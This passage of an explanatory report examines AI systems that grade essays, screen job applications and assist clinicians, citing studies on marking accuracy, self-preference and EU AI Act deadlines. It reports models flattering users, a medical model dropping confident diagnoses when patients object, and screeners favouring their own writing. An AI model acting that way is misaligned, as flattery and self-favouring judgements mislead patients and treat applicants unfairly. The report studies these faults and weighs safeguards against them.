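Testing organisations usually want agreement of at least 0.70 before they use automated marking, and human markers agree with each other at about 0.745 on these essays. The best of the 18 openly available models scored 0.604 on the full set of 1,000 essays. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.748, but on only 50 essays, so its true agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 0.59 to 0.85.

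All 18 models avoided the ends of the scale. On average, they gave 4.0 to essays that people had given a 6, and 2.15 to essays that people had given a 1. The models' marks were less closely tied to length than the human marks were (a correlation of 0.42, against 0.73), so a preference for length doesn't explain the errors. The typical model marked the shortest fifth of essays about half a mark too high and the longest fifth about 0.8 of a mark too low.

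Rangel and Davalos then used 100 human-marked essays to work out how to convert measures such as word count into marks. Word count alone reached a QWK of 0.688, higher than any of the 18 models reached without such a conversion. Combining word count with the average of three models' marks raised the QWK to 0.758, which matches the agreement between human markers. But a school that used this formula would give students a reason to pad their essays. The human markers may also have given some credit for length itself, in which case a model that matched their marks more closely would have the same fault.

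Evidence on other kinds of polish is mixed. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), informal language and non-native phrasing consistently lowered AI marks for essays but not for mathematics, where the models gave most answers nearly full marks. A scoring system tested in *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) gave no extra credit for padding, and spelling mistakes had little effect until more than 30% of the characters were wrong. This difference may be because that system judged the content of answers rather than writing quality.

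Rangel and Davalos gave the models only the marking criteria and the essay, so their results don't show whether a student could get a higher mark by sounding confident. This seems plausible because Sharma and colleagues found that chatbots praised a text more when the user claimed to like it. Reward models also tend to score a wrong answer higher when it is stated without doubt. Researchers could test both effects by having a model mark the same essays with and without hedging, and with and without a note saying the student expects a top grade.

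### A small bias at the pass mark

An AI marker can have an average error of zero and still pass students who should fail. Suppose 1,000 students sit an exam with a pass mark of 50, and 600 of them deserve to pass. Thirty students deserve each mark from 46 to 49. The AI gives these 120 students two points too many, and gives 240 students who deserve 60 or more one point too few. The 240 extra points cancel the 240 missing ones, so the average error is zero, but the 60 students who deserve 48 or 49 now pass.

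| Deserved mark | Scripts | AI mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 30 | 48 | Fail |
| 47 | 30 | 49 | Fail |
| 48 | 30 | 50 | Pass by mistake |
| 49 | 30 | 51 | Pass by mistake |

Of the 400 students who should have failed, 60 (15%) pass. They make up one in 11 of the 660 students who pass. With an ordinary spread of marks, the correlation between the AI's marks and the marks students deserved would still be above 0.99, so a school that checked only the average and the correlation would not notice the problem.

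The school can correct the mistakes with little work if it knows where to look. Suppose another 60 scripts really deserve a 50 or 51. A second marker would then find all 60 mistakes by re-marking the 120 scripts to which the AI gave 50 or 51.

### AI screeners and AI-written applications

Employers increasingly use AI to screen applications, and applicants increasingly use it to write them. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) used 2,245 CVs written by people before AI tools were common. Language models rewrote only the summary at the top of each CV. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one, without access to the rest of the CV.

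After adjusting for measures of writing quality, the researchers found a bias of 67% to 82% in favour of the model's own version for most large models. By their definition, this is the difference between two probabilities:

bias = P(model chooses its own summary) − P(model chooses the human summary)

A bias of 67% means the model would choose a summary it wrote about 84% of the time, and a bias of 82% means about 91%. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own summaries.

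Xu and colleagues attribute this to models recognising their own writing. That may be only part of the explanation, because GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 did not consistently prefer their own summaries to other models'. They may have favoured a style that many AI models share.

Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, found more direct evidence that writing style affects AI scores. Eleven models wrote cover letters for the same candidates, and nine of those models scored the applications from 1 to 10. Letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above average, while those by a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop scored 0.53 below. Readability and similarity to the job advertisement explained much of the pattern, and the study found little sign that the evaluators otherwise favoured letters by particular models.

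The largest advantage shrank from 0.45 to 0.12 points when the screeners also saw the CV. Even then, with the worst combination of models, about two of 25 well-qualified candidates lost their place to weaker ones because of which model wrote their letter. The effect in Xu and colleagues' simulations might also be smaller if the screening model saw the whole CV.

In both experiments, the facts about each candidate stayed the same, and no applicant had to flatter the screener. The errors come mainly from a preference for certain kinds of writing, which may partly reflect what human raters rewarded in training. Employers also lose information when everyone's letter is polished. Pagan and colleagues cite a study of a freelance work site, which estimated that this loss led employers to hire highly able workers 19% less often.

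### Which safeguards work

Keeping a person's opinions from the model is one of the better-supported safeguards. In Manoranjan and colleagues' experiment, MedGemma, a medical model, abandoned 1.9% of the diagnoses it had been most confident about when the patient asked only a neutral question, and 26.7% when the patient mildly objected. A clinic could therefore record the AI's first assessment before showing it the patient's theory. However, the clinic can't withhold everything the patient says, because the same sentence may contain both an opinion and a symptom.

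Employers can apply the same idea by removing the cover letter or personal summary and scoring only qualifications and experience. In Xu and colleagues' study, telling the model to ignore who wrote a summary, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, reduced the bias by 17% to 63% but never eliminated it.

Fixed criteria are necessary but don't guarantee consistent judgements. Rangel and Davalos gave every model the official marking criteria, and Peng and colleagues gave theirs the medical guidelines, yet many models performed poorly. Marked examples may help more than longer instructions because they show what a script worth a 2 or a 5 looks like.

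A second marker helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Taking the median mark from Rangel and Davalos's three best models gave a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK, a measure of agreement between markers) of 0.594, slightly below the best model alone, because all three avoided high and low marks. A human second marker is more likely to notice this problem, but should mark the script before seeing the AI's score.

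People who see the AI's answer often defer to it. In an experiment described in *BiasLab* (2026), people who chose job candidates with help from a racially biased AI followed its preferences up to 90% of the time. People without the AI chose candidates from different groups equally often. Recruiters did better in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), which measured gender fairness with a score that was higher for fairer results. The AI's recommendations scored at most 0.699, and the recruiters' choices from those recommendations scored 0.791. Recruiters who searched without the AI scored 0.813, so review removed much of the bias but not all.

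Reviewers also need time. Some social workers in the Ada Lovelace Institute's study spent a few minutes checking an AI transcript, while others spent hours. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) argues that employers should set aside some of the time AI saves for this checking, instead of using all of it to increase caseloads.

### When human assessors are scarce or inconsistent

Human assessment also has faults. Two trained markers often give the same essay different marks, and earlier studies found that spelling mistakes considerably affected human markers' scores. An AI can mark a class's 150 essays for about a dollar or less, so a teacher could use it to give feedback on drafts that nobody would otherwise have time to read. A wrong mark on a draft does little harm if the student can question it and the final grade doesn't depend on it.

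The case for AI notes is even stronger. Parker says that social workers in Britain spend only about 20% of their week with the people they help, and that a checked AI transcript may be as good as an overstretched worker's own notes. Some workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute that AI had cleared their backlog or captured details they would have forgotten. The Dutch cardiologists spent about 30% less time on documentation. A fair test would count the errors and omissions in both AI notes and the notes that busy people actually write.

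### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act treats many of these uses as high-risk. In education, these include AI that decides admissions or evaluates what students have learned, and in employment, AI that filters applications or evaluates candidates. In medicine, AI that sorts emergency patients by urgency or decides who is eligible for public healthcare is high-risk, and so is AI in many medical devices. An AI scribe that only transcribes a conversation may fall outside these categories.

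Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, test accuracy and design the system so that a person can oversee it. The Act specifically mentions the danger that people will automatically rely on a system's output. Organisations that use such a system must assign people with the right training and authority to oversee it.

As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in education and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. One reason for the delay was to give companies time to get the technical standards they need to comply, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The amendment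 also makes it easier to process personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This could help with tests like Rickman's.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. EU data protection law also restricts decisions with serious consequences that software alone makes. But an employer who has a recruiter approve the AI's shortlist may fall outside that restriction. Until December 2027, the AI Act doesn't require the recruiter to have the training or authority to overrule the AI.
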